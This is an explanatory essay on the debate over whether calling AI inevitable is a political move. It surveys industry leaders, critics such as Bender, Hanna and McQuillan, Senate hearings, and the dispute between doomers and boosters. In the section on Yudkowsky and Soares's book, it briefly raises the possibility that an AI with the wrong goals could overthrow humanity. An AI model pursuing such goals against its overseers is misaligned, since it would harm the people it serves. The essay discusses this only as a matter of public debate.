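# The argument that calling AI inevitable is a political move

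## What does it mean to call AI inevitable, and who objects?

The inevitability narrative is the claim, or the unstated assumption, that companies will build artificial intelligence and everyone else will adopt it, whatever anyone decides. Some critics of the industry argue that this narrative is a political move. They say it benefits the companies that build AI, because people who believe they have no choice stop demanding one. The critics accuse both those who promise abundance from AI and those who warn that it may end in catastrophe of making this move.

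This dispute is about whether anyone has a choice about AI, and evidence of how well AI works doesn't settle that. A town or a trade can turn down a machine that does everything its makers promise, and a poor product can spread widely because managers bought it.

### What company leaders have said

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, opens *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 post on his own blog, with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing returns from behind a black hole's event horizon, so the metaphor leaves little room for going back. Altman never uses the word "inevitable", but TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp* presented the post as showing that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do, "is now inevitable". He wants society to settle the "broad bounds"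 within which people use the technology, but he does not ask it to decide whether to build the technology. A year later, Fortune (2026) reported, he had begun to think about what comes after superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability.

Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has been blunter. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, he called AI's progress "inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop", and added, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." Steering meant influencing the order in which companies build things, the uses they choose and the details of the rollout. He went further in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, was "fundamentally untenable", and that its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor".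 He thought a slight slowdown was the most that was possible, and that democracies might achieve it by keeping advanced chips away from autocracies.

Eight months later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies have to slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on the risks can keep up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported him, according to AFP's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026). But Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported that some tech leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. On 30 November Amodei published a second part. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a coming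 model (the first and largest stage of its training) to improve security. He also proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, and wrote that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of its builders and of the societies that govern them.

Between January and September, Amodei went from writing about the pace of AI as something nobody can change to writing about it as something companies and governments ought to decide. He still treats the building of AI as something nobody can change. In the September essay he holds that abstaining either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

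The narrative is harder to quote when it is unstated, because it lies in the choice of question. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) launched a blog for OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, speaking for himself rather than the company. He wrote that the team's one overarching question is how to restructure free society to preserve individual rights and agency. That is a reasonable question for a planning team, but asking it presupposes that society needs restructuring.

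### Three claims under one word

Statements like these run together at least three claims.

The irreversibility claim is that nobody can withdraw or uninvent the AI that already exists. For example, when a parent asks at a school meeting whether the class could go back to homework without chatbots, a teacher might reply that the genie is out of the bottle. Whether the claim is true depends partly on how a company released its system. If anyone can download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, then copies sit on private machines worldwide and no authority can collect them. If people can reach the model only through the company's servers, the company can switch it off. Amodei himself relies on the second case in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), which proposes that the most advanced models should pass safety tests, as aircraft do, and that a release which falls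 short should be "blocked or reversed". The claim is therefore close to true of some AI systems and false of others. Nobody can uninvent the general know-how, but people have stopped making plenty of things they still know how to make.

The development claim is that someone will build more capable AI, no matter who abstains. For example, an engineer might tell a friend that she turned down a job at an AI company on principle, and the friend might reply that the company will hire the next person on its list. Testing this forecast about other people would mean finding out which firms and states have the chips, money and staff, what they want, and whether they could check one another's compliance with an agreement to hold back. The number of chatbots already in use is nearly irrelevant. Most of what Amodei wrote in 2025 and January 2026 concerns this claim, which rests on an argument from competition.

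The adoption claim is that a given person, workplace, school or state must use AI or be left behind. A manager might make it to a team when new software licences arrive. Altman makes a mild version of it when he predicts that experts will probably keep their lead over novices "as long as they embrace the new tools". Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, sums up the message the public hears as "get on board or be left in the dust". The useful evidence on this claim comes from particular cases and shows whether a translator, a hospital or a small firm does worse without AI, by how much, and who wrote the rules it competes under.

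That last item matters because sometimes an adoption claim is true only because somebody made it true. The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, an essay by the technology writer L. M. Sacasas, gives two American examples: Ohio State University has mandated the use of AI as part of an "AI Fluency" initiative, and Purdue University is making "AI competency" a condition of graduating. A student under Purdue's rule has to learn to use AI to get her degree, but the university did not have to make that rule. Devlin, a professor of artificial intelligence and society at King's College London, reports that 70 per cent of the people her institute asked, in a study of the British public, thought it would be difficult or impossible for them to avoid AI. This is decent evidence that individuals feel they have little choice, but it doesn't show that the firms and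 public bodies around them had none.

A person can accept any one of the three claims and reject the others. Someone may grant that models already downloaded cannot be recalled and still think governments could halt the training of larger ones. Someone else may be certain that a stronger model will be built somewhere, and see no reason for the local primary school to buy it. A job-seeker may need the tools this year and believe that a union contract or a law could change that by next year. People make mistakes when they use the evidence for one claim to support another, as when a head of department argues that nobody can uninvent ChatGPT, so all staff must have it on their computers.

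### The terms of the dispute

Critics often describe the inevitability narrative as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. Devlin objects that this view glosses over human decisions and power structures, and so makes a choice look like a fact of nature. The label fits Amodei's remark about the transistor well, but it fits the rest of his case less well because that case rests on human motives. He expects AI to arrive because companies want the money and states want the military advantage. Someone can think those motives are too strong to overcome without thinking that technology has its own logic, and an objection to determinism alone does not answer that position.

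Refusal means declining to build, buy, use or permit a technology, alone or with others. It differs from reform, which seeks a better version of the technology. A union is seeking reform when it negotiates over how its employer's software scores workers, and practicing refusal when it keeps the software out of the workplace. The claim that "we can steer it" allows for reform but rules out refusal.

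Critics often call someone who believes that AI will soon bring very large benefits a booster. A doomer is someone who believes that advanced AI may well destroy or disempower humanity, and the word is often an insult. Journalists use both terms too, as in the headline of AFP's *Doomers and boosters* (2026). The two labels can fit the same person. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and also warns that people may lose control of it. In January he criticised "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk. In September he noted that critics accuse Anthropic of both doomerism and hype.

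Bender and Hanna use the term "AI hype" for inflated claims about AI that get people to buy, invest or comply. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) contains an extreme example, in which a former chief business officer at Google said that the company was "creating God". Hype concerns what AI can do. Disproving all of it would not disprove the claim that AI adoption is inevitable, because employers can require people to use mediocre software too.

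### An objection older than chatbots

Critics objected to claims of inevitability decades before the present AI industry, and the early critics did not base their objection on the machines being bad. In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chat program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's words into questions. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) recounts that Weizenbaum wanted to show how easily a program could simulate understanding, and was astonished when people credited ELIZA with empathy and personality. He became one of the field's fiercest critics.

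In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), in passages that The Convivial Society reprints, Weizenbaum called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience" because those who believe it no longer feel responsible for what they do. "But in fact there are actors," he wrote. His argument is moral, and he addressed it above all to people who teach computer science. He describes a university officer who defended an unpopular decision by asking what good a moral stand would have done, and answers that the good of a moral act lies in the act itself. Weizenbaum's position therefore holds even if the development claim is true. The engineer who turned down the job may have been right to do so even though someone else took it. But his argument gives no reason to expect that refusals will add up to a different outcome.

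The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), which Leach quotes, that "by far the greatest latitude of choice" exists when people first introduce a technology. Afterwards the early decisions become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, and the flexibility is gone for practical purposes. One of his cases is a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. The machine worked and large farms could afford it, but the tomato industry lost an estimated 32,000 jobs, and an organisation representing farm workers sued university officials for spending public money to benefit a few private interests. Many people dismissed the objectors as "antitechnology".

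On Winner's account, the irreversibility claim describes something real, since technologies do become hard to remove. But they become so because of earlier choices, which somebody made and could have made differently. This implies that people should decide early, which is difficult because of the Collingridge dilemma. As Amodei states it in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, people often cannot anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He uses the dilemma to explain why Anthropic at first asked lawmakers only for transparency rules and waited for clearer evidence before it sought binding ones. If Winner is right, waiting reduces the options available, because people have the most choice while the effects are still unclear. Winner's passage was Leach's reason for studying the first US Senate hearings on AI oversight, six sessions in 2023 and 2024 with 21 witnesses.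 She found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

In 2012 Sacasas coined the term "Borg Complex" for the way some commentators claim, or take for granted, that nobody can hold out against a new technology. The name comes from the *Star Trek* aliens who tell their victims that resistance is futile. He listed eight symptoms, including using "Luddite" as a casual slur, paying lip service to concerns before dismissing them, and predicting a bleak future for those who hold out. The list is useful for spotting the inevitability narrative when nobody states it, but it is a weak test of whether the narrative is true, since a pundit can show all eight symptoms and still be correct that a technology will spread.

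He gives more of an argument for his later phrase, "manufactured inevitability." The Convivial Society essay calls it curious that some of the people who profess certainty about AI's arrival use so much wealth and power to impose it. This counts against the claim that AI would spread without anyone pushing it, but less against a company that expects someone to build AI and is spending to be the one that does.

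Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist long at Harvard Business School, argued in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that "inevitabilism", her name for the doctrine that computing must spread into every part of life, conceals the commercial interests of those who promote it. Under surveillance capitalism, companies collect data on what people do and use it to predict and alter their behaviour. Leach notes that this business relies on a lack of oversight. A public that takes the spread of data collection for granted has little reason to demand oversight. Weizenbaum had asked what belief in inevitability does to the believer's conscience, while Zuboff asked who profits when other people believe in it. Her point is a reason to check the claim but does not refute it, since people who profit from a prediction can still be right.

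The critics of AI who now press this objection hardest draw on both questions. Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, wrote *The AI Con* (2025), a book against AI hype. Hanna is the director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works independently of the large technology companies. Dan McQuillan, a lecturer in creative and social computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, argued for refusing much of AI outright in *Resisting AI* (2022), published shortly before ChatGPT's release.

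## Why do the critics call inevitability a political claim?

Bender, Hanna, McQuillan and the writers who side with them make roughly the same argument, though none of them sets it out in order. It has five steps:

1. People whose names are mostly on record decided to build AI, to pay for it and to release it.
2. Calling AI inevitable leaves those people and their decisions out of the story.
3. People who believe that AI is inevitable stop asking whether to have it and ask only how.
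4. The companies that build AI gain, because fewer people try to stop or limit them.
5. People should therefore judge the claim as a bid for power, and not only as a forecast.

A sentence from William Dally's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2023 is a good test of these steps. Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, said, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." Leach quotes him in her study of the hearings and also gives his reasons, which were that the algorithms were public and that anyone could send AI software anywhere "at the press of a button".

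### The genie, step by step

AI became widely available through people's decisions. Researchers chose to publish the algorithms, and companies chose to let people download some models. Bender and Hanna describe one early decision in *The AI Con*. In December 2012, during a research conference near Lake Tahoe, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and two of his graduate students secretly auctioned a company that had no product, only a paper showing their success with deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots. Microsoft, Google, the Chinese search company Baidu and a London start-up called DeepMind bid, and Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million and sold to Google.

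People made every decision in that story, as the argument requires. But three other bidders wanted the company and could have bought it if Google had stayed away. A defender of the development claim can agree that people made all the decisions and still doubt that a different decision by one of them would have changed much.

Dally's sentence doesn't mention anyone opening the bottle. People also say that AI is thirsty, for instance, when companies are using water to run their systems. Talking this way "shifts the people out of the frame", Bender said on KQED's public-radio podcast *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, though a speaker can do that without meaning to. The genie metaphor also lumps together software, which can be sent at the press of a button, and Nvidia's chips, which travel as cargo that customs officers can stop.

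If AI is inevitable, it seems pointless to ask whether anyone should build it, and people can only discuss how to live with it. People constantly tell Bender that AI is "here to stay" and that everyone must learn to live with it. She calls this "a bid to steal our agency because the future is not written". She had used the phrase in May 2025 on another podcast, *Tech Won't Save Us*, which Humbert quotes in *AI is not inevitable*. By agency she means the ability to decide. Telling staff that chatbots are inevitable takes away their choice only if they believe it, whereas an employer who requires them to use one takes it away whatever they think.

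Bender's accusation that a choice is being stolen from people is true only if they had that choice. The claim that the future is not written applies to everything, so it doesn't show which parts of AI's future are still open, or to whom.

Nvidia stood to gain from the claim that AI can't be stopped, because a senator who believes it has less reason to restrict chip sales. Dally asked the senators to weigh their worries about security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area". Leach finds it odd that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable and also warned that heavy regulation would hold it back. Both statements can be true only if they are about different things. AI may be certain to arrive somewhere, while one country's or company's lead could easily be lost. On that reading, the witnesses wanted to protect the lead, which is roughly what the critics say.

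The political theorist Jodi Dean, in *The inevitability fetish*, gives the best support for the conclusion that people should treat the claim as a bid for power. She calls it "a statement of the strong: we can do this and will do this." Unlike a weather forecaster, who has no control over the rain, the head of an AI company who forecasts AI is partly forecasting what he will do himself. Listeners can therefore reasonably take his forecast as an announcement of his plans and ask who agreed to them. This argument fits Altman better than Dally, who was mostly reporting what other people had already published, and it hardly fits a teacher who repeats the line about the genie in a staff meeting.

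### A forecast that helps itself come true

Dean also argues that the claim is circular. AI companies need billions from investors, and they raise the money by saying that AI is certain to come. Without that talk, they would lack the money to build AI, "which makes it less inevitable".

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) make a similar point through the history of the idea. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge published what they identify as the first statement that a technological "singularity" was inevitable. He meant a point at which machines more intelligent than people would transform human life. Vinge was less sure how this would happen than that it would, and he wrote that the "how" was not important. Ten years later he added a human mechanism, arguing that there was so much to gain from such machines that people would stop at nothing to build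 them first.

Fisher and Severini, who work in Georgetown University's government department, point out that believing rivals will build AI creates competition to build it. A company that expects a rival to succeed has a reason to hurry, which gives the rival a reason to hurry too. They also argue that confident forecasts about AI depend at least as much on views of how history moves as on technical knowledge. If so, engineers have no special authority over much of the claim that AI is inevitable.

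Even so, every company may know that the race continues only because everyone believes in it, and still be unable to leave on its own.

Dean separates three messages that people conflate when they call AI inevitable: nobody can stop it, nobody should, and everybody should spread it as fast as possible. She notes that death is also inevitable, but hardly anyone concludes that there should be more of it.

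Dean is harshest on people on the left who take AI's arrival for granted and ask only for a basic income or an AI agent of their own. She thinks they are "echoing the will and desire of the strong". That is unfair to some of them, because a union can negotiate redundancy terms in case the software comes without agreeing that it must. A reader also objected, in a comment under the essay, that volunteers develop AI models and give them away, and that one person built OpenClaw, an AI agent that became famous in early 2026. If that is right, more people than Dean's "tech lords" make decisions about AI, and they are harder for a government to find.

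### Did the senators come to believe it?

Leach tried to provide evidence that people who believe in inevitability stop asking "whether." To find shared assumptions about AI, she sorted about 15 hours of testimony from the six hearings into themes, mostly in passages of about three lines. She drew on Winner and the political theorist Steven Lukes, who studied a hidden kind of power that works by shaping what people think their interests are. She found three assumptions that witnesses from industry often voiced and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies serve American values by building it.

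Senator Cory Booker said "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". Altman said OpenAI could either give institutions time to adjust or build a powerful system in secret and drop it on the world "all at once". He did not mention the option of not building it. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers around. Leach concludes that this logic of inevitability "has a direct impact" on how the senators saw their role.

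Leach's method can't show that. Sorting testimony by theme shows that senators and witnesses voiced the same belief, but not who got it from whom, and she did not examine how anyone voted. She quotes Dally's genie metaphor before Booker's, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not get it from Dally's testimony.

Blumenthal is a difficult case for her. She reads him as concluding that there would be no law to slow AI or even to "meaningfully shape" it. Yet in September 2023 he and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a framework for a law that would have required companies developing the most advanced models to get a licence from an independent oversight body. Blumenthal doubted that a pause would happen but wanted strict rules anyway, and even his gold rush comparison sounds like a call for more enforcement.

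Blumenthal had given up on refusing AI and was pursuing reform. That is a smaller effect than Leach claims, but it closely matches the critics' argument, because he had moved from asking whether AI should be developed to asking how. This doesn't show that talk of inevitability caused the change. He may have thought that a pause didn't have enough votes to pass.

Leach also overstates how far the industry dominated the witness list. She writes in one place that ten of sixteen participants represented the industry, but in another that 21 people testified, which matches her appendix. She labels eight of the 21 simply as tech industry, and five more have a present or past tie to it alongside some other role. The industry's share was therefore 38 or 62 per cent, depending on whether those five are included. Not all the witnesses thought AI was unstoppable, either. The computer scientists Yoshua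 Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both testified, had signed an open letter in 2023 asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

### Salesmanship or habit

The critics disagree about why people believe AI is inevitable. Bender and Hanna attribute this belief to salesmanship. They call AI a con, "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets", and accuse both those who warn of doom and those who promise plenty of helping to sell it. Hype works through the fear of missing out. Hanna told KQED that managers fear their competitors, teachers fear failing their students, and workers fear that colleagues will outpace them. Managers who accept the message then pass it on to their staff.

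When people ask Bender whether students will be left behind, she often replies, "where is everybody going?" That is a good reply to someone who assumes that AI leads somewhere better, but it is less helpful to a graduate who already knows that all her possible employers ask for experience with AI.

McQuillan thinks people can come to see AI as inevitable without anyone deceiving them. The cultural theorist Mark Fisher used the phrase "capitalist realism" for the sense that capitalism is the only workable system. In Computer Weekly's *AI interview* in 2023, McQuillan said people are starting to see AI in the same way. He said they are used to others making decisions without consulting them, and they accept decisions about AI too.

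McQuillan argues that governments gain as well as companies. After the 2008 financial crash, public services faced more demand with less money. *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (McQuillan, 2022), an essay he adapted from *Resisting AI*, argues that software for ranking people appealed to officials who had to decide which claimants deserved help. He regards this as rationing and says it alters the welfare system "without any democratic debate".

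One of McQuillan's examples is NarxCare, an American database that scores patients on their risk of misusing opioids. It sometimes counted medicine prescribed for pets against their owners, and doctors and hospitals refused painkillers to people who badly needed them. McQuillan expects systems like this to move societies towards authoritarian rule, as people lose services or freedoms because of scores they cannot see or challenge. He told Computer Weekly that he was not calling AI fascist, but that it "lends itself to those kinds of solutions".

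Stürmer and Carrigan, who reviewed McQuillan's book for the London School of Economics, admired its explanations of machine learning but complained that it lacks the detailed technical analysis to support its claims about society. They found the link between AI and fascism "more tenuous" and thought McQuillan rarely goes beyond what twentieth-century critics had already said about bureaucracy. This weakens his claim that AI in particular leads towards authoritarian rule, since a department with paper files could do much of what he describes. It does less to weaken his claim that governments chose these systems, because the evidence for that comes from budgets and policy papers.

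Another problem, which the reviewers don't raise, is that McQuillan objects to other people's certainty about AI but is very certain himself. He writes that AI "will thus become" a form of government that decides who may live and who may die, and that it will take only a severe enough crisis to bring about a new eugenics run by machines.

### Does AI have to be bad at its job?

Bender and Hanna argue at length that AI products don't do what their sellers promise. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, tries not to rely on that premise. *Artificial Power* (2025) warns that accepting the industry's present course as inevitable will leave much of the public with less say over their lives, "whether or not the technology even works well". The institute thinks people should ask whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society instead of whether ChatGPT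 is useful. A few companies own the data centres, hold the data and control the routes to customers, and they will have more power if their products work perfectly.

In its chapter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the AI Now Institute describes how talk of AGI helps companies with governments. The institute says such talk adds a "veneer of inevitability", because if one company doesn't build AGI another will, and this gives officials an excuse to do nothing about the AI already in use. The same chapter cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The institute's argument doesn't need this survey and would be stronger without it, since opinions about what AI can do go out of date quickly.

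AI Now's argument is stronger than one that depends on AI failing, but how well AI works still affects what a society should choose. A hospital can turn down a system that reads scans better than its radiologists do, but its patients will get worse care as a result.

### How the critics would bring the question back

Bender wants people to start by dropping the term "AI". In her interview with Hendrix in *Taking on the AI Con* (2025), she suggested that they ask instead what a system automates, what its input and output are, and whether anyone could sensibly get from one to the other. A recording of speech contains enough information to make a transcript, but a photograph of a face doesn't contain enough to identify a criminal, because criminality is not a feature of faces. Her next questions are whose labour went into the training data, how the developers tested the system, and whether they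 tested it for the use at hand. She also asks who benefits, who might be harmed and what those people could do about it. These questions draw attention back to the people involved and treat refusal as an ordinary option. If nobody will answer them, Bender takes that as a strong reason to say no.

According to Mulvihill's summary in *CBR*, she and Hanna propose three principles for governments in the book's last chapter. Authorities should enforce existing laws without exempting AI, set bright-line rules against unacceptable uses, and make companies prove that their products are not harmful. A bright-line rule forbids a use outright instead of weighing each case, so it amounts to refusing that use by law. AI Now also wants such rules, but considers worker organising the clearest path.

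Everyone else can practise "strategic refusal" (p. 190), which Afary (2026), in *AI as the Logic of Capitalist Domination*, explains as neither using AI nor feeding it. Bender and Hanna accept some automation, favouring tools for specific tasks that are designed with the people they affect. Bender told KQED that automatic transcription can be acceptable if the user checks the result, but that she sees no reasonable use for chatbots like ChatGPT. By Mulvihill's account, the duty to resist falls on those in a position to do so, which exempts an employee who would lose her job by resisting.

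The book also recommends ridicule, including mocking friends who post AI pictures. In a passage that Eye magazine quotes, it argues that piercing the bubble around Altman and his kind helps to "upset the idea" that AI must spread into every area of life. If belief in inevitability is partly a mood, mockery is a sensible way to attack it, though it may also annoy people who like the pictures.

McQuillan has little faith in laws because he thinks today's governments are continuous with more authoritarian ones to come. He proposes workers' councils and people's councils, in which the people a system affects would decide about it themselves. One model is the Lucas Plan of 1976, in which workers at Lucas Aerospace, with thousands of jobs at risk, proposed designing socially useful products instead of military ones. Schneider, reviewing McQuillan's *Resisting AI*, calls the recent record of such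 assemblies "tragically meager" and says no notable ones formed against ChatGPT. He still sees a use for the book, because he thinks theory should keep ideas like abolishing ChatGPT thinkable, even if that may now seem as unthinkable as abolishing Google.

Mansouri and Bailey, two academics at the University of Birmingham, have tried to list the choices. Their paper *How to be ‘anti-AI’ in the 21st century* (Mansouri and Bailey, 2025) describes AI as "irredeemably harmful, seemingly inevitable, yet open to contestation". In a later summary, Bailey and Mansouri (2025) list regulation (which they expect companies to water down), switching off, lawsuits, strikes and direct action, such as immobilising driverless cars in San Francisco with traffic cones. They concede that an unfettered rollout of AI is "currently the most likely scenario" but deny that it is inevitable. Someone who holds both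 views has a reason to act, because action can make that outcome less likely.

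## Does the criticism fit people who warn of AI catastrophe?

On KQED, Bender called people who fear AI and people who celebrate it "two sides of the same coin". She said doomers believe that AI is a thing and that "it's imminent, it's inevitable, and it's gonna kill us all", while boosters believe the same except that AI will solve all our problems instead of killing us. If she is right, people who warn of extinction help AI companies even when they don't mean to, because their listeners conclude that nobody can stop AI.

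*The AI Con* opens in late 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began the eighth of nine forums on AI by asking everyone present for their p(doom) and p(hope). P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. The guests included Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI's head of preparedness. Answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna write that such estimates come from "fantasy rather than data", and they call the talk of p(doom) a ruse that stops people noticing the harm AI already does. They would rather senators thought about Porcha Woodruff. Detroit police arrested her in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, because facial recognition software had wrongly matched her to a car thief.

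They are right that there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate, so an estimate of 0 has no more data behind it than any other. Answers ranging from 0 to 90 per cent also suggest that the guests had no common method. But someone whose p(doom) is 20 per cent thinks the catastrophe will probably not happen, so they do not consider it inevitable. The criticism fits the question better than the answers. Schumer led the Senate, and Kaplan and Mądry worked for companies building the technology, yet he asked for odds, as if none of them could affect the outcome, when he could have asked what they planned to do.

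In McQuillan and Megson-Smith (2023), an article for his publisher's blog, McQuillan calls the existential threat from AI "a bullshit concern and one that distracts from the real issues". He thinks the real issue is that generative AI will widen inequalities, with disastrous results for people who are already marginalised.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects to the forecasting. Véliz (2026) wrote *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* in response to a week of alarming statements from the industry, including talk of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030. She thinks most predictions contain "veiled orders", and that believing them uncritically amounts to "obeying in advance". Like Dean, she thinks a sales forecast can help bring about what it predicts. She adds that an executive can use fear in the same way, by frightening people into giving him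 more power to control what he is building.

Véliz's argument works less well for a plain warning. People who believe that AI will kill them have a reason to stop it, which would make the forecast false. So her argument applies to someone who predicts catastrophe and asks for power or money to build AI, but hardly at all to someone who asks for a ban. Véliz herself writes that she doesn't want to stop AI or even slow it down, though she would stop technologies that surveil and predict. Some of the people who warn of catastrophe are more opposed to building AI in general than she is.

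### Do doomers exaggerate what AI can do?

Bender told KQED that doomerism is another kind of hype, because a company that says its system could kill everyone is also saying that the system is very powerful. That is a fair suspicion about a company with a system to sell, but a strange one about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They have no chatbot to sell, though they do have a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about AI, and Soares is its president.

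Doomers may still sincerely overrate AI. In *AGI*, an April 2025 episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2025) read aloud from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within about two years. Bender ridiculed the idea that text generators were "clearly steps away from being able to do actual programming". But they were, and coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, spread quickly through the industry in early 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's five authors, counts this among its successes.

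The doomers may still be wrong about extinction, even though they are right about programming. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, calls its central thesis unproven. The reviewer thinks the thesis depends on three questions the book doesn't settle: how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Doomers who are nearly certain of the outcome have to be nearly certain of all three answers.

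### Do they distract people from present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction make people care less about the harm AI does now. They trace this criticism of the warnings partly to Hanna and Bender's 2023 article in Scientific American, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to human survival, another read five about present problems such as bias, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. All four groups then rated the dangers of AI.

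The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people thought more likely than catastrophe regardless of which headlines they read. One result from the second experiment did suggest distraction. Readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment showed no such effect.

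The online survey is good evidence that a few headlines don't crowd out people's other worries. But Bender and Hanna mostly accuse lawmakers, investors and executives of being distracted, and a survey of the public can't test that. A better test would be to count the hours of hearings and the research grants devoted to immediate and long-term risks. Schumer wrote after his forum that AI posed "both immediate and long-term risks", so he was at least still aware of the immediate ones.

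### Do they belong to the industry?

Hanna told KQED that boosters and doomers are often the same people, or move in the same circles. As an example, she said the lead author of *AI 2027* "works at OpenAI", but Daniel Kokotajlo had left the company in 2024. Bender had read out the website's description of him as a "former OpenAI researcher" on their podcast months before the interview.

The mistake matters because an OpenAI employee who writes about extinction might be advertising his employer's product, but that motive doesn't easily explain why a man who has left the company wants governments to slow it down. A past job is weak evidence of loyalty. Hanna used to be a senior research scientist at Google, and that doesn't make her Google's ally. Her example also concerned employment, so it isn't evidence about who pays for the warnings.

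Some people, such as Amodei, both warn of AI catastrophe and build AI. But Bender and Hanna sometimes blame the people who give the warnings for what AI companies are doing. *The ouroboros of hype* (Walters, 2025) quotes a passage from their book in which they say they would expect people who claim to care about humanity's future to be working to cut carbon emissions. Instead they see "a mad dash towards ever-larger models", which use more and more energy. The companies are making that dash. Yudkowsky and Soares want it to end, which would also slow the growth in energy use that Bender and Hanna complain of.

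### Do they think AI is inevitable?

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional. The reviewer in *Book Review* takes it to mean that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques, then everyone dies, though the reviewer would add "probably". The claim leaves open whether anyone will build superintelligence, and it gives people a reason not to.

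Yudkowsky and Soares draw the same conclusion and call for an international halt. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they argue that OpenAI and other large companies are trying to build such a system now. They therefore expect it to arrive if nobody intervenes, but they don't think intervention is impossible. Of the beliefs Bender attributes to doomers, these two hold that "AI is a thing" and perhaps that it is "imminent", but not that it is "inevitable".

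Others have asked for something similar. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably, and until there was "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

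The second condition is close to what critics of inevitability want, which is for the public to have a say in whether companies build the technology. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, objects that tech companies are going ahead without "broad public consent". But it also promotes AI tools short of superintelligence, which it says could bring about a "pro-human AI renaissance". Someone could sign the statement and still want chatbots in every school. The ban would not affect the software that welfare offices use today, which McQuillan objects to.

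The charge of inevitability applies much better to people who expect that AI may bring catastrophe but build it anyway because they think others will. In May 2023, as Hoes and Gilardi recount, leading AI scientists and company chief executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Chief executives could sign this statement and continue training models. The 2025 call for a ban is more restrictive, because no chief executive could honestly sign it while keeping superintelligence as the company's goal.

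These builders use the claim that AI development is inevitable to turn its danger into a reason to continue. Amodei continues because he believes authoritarian powers would build AI instead. Without that belief, thinking his product might kill everyone would give him a strong reason to stop making it. He may be right about the authoritarian powers, but his case for building depends on AI being unstoppable, which supporters of a ban have to deny.

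### The two endings of *AI 2027*

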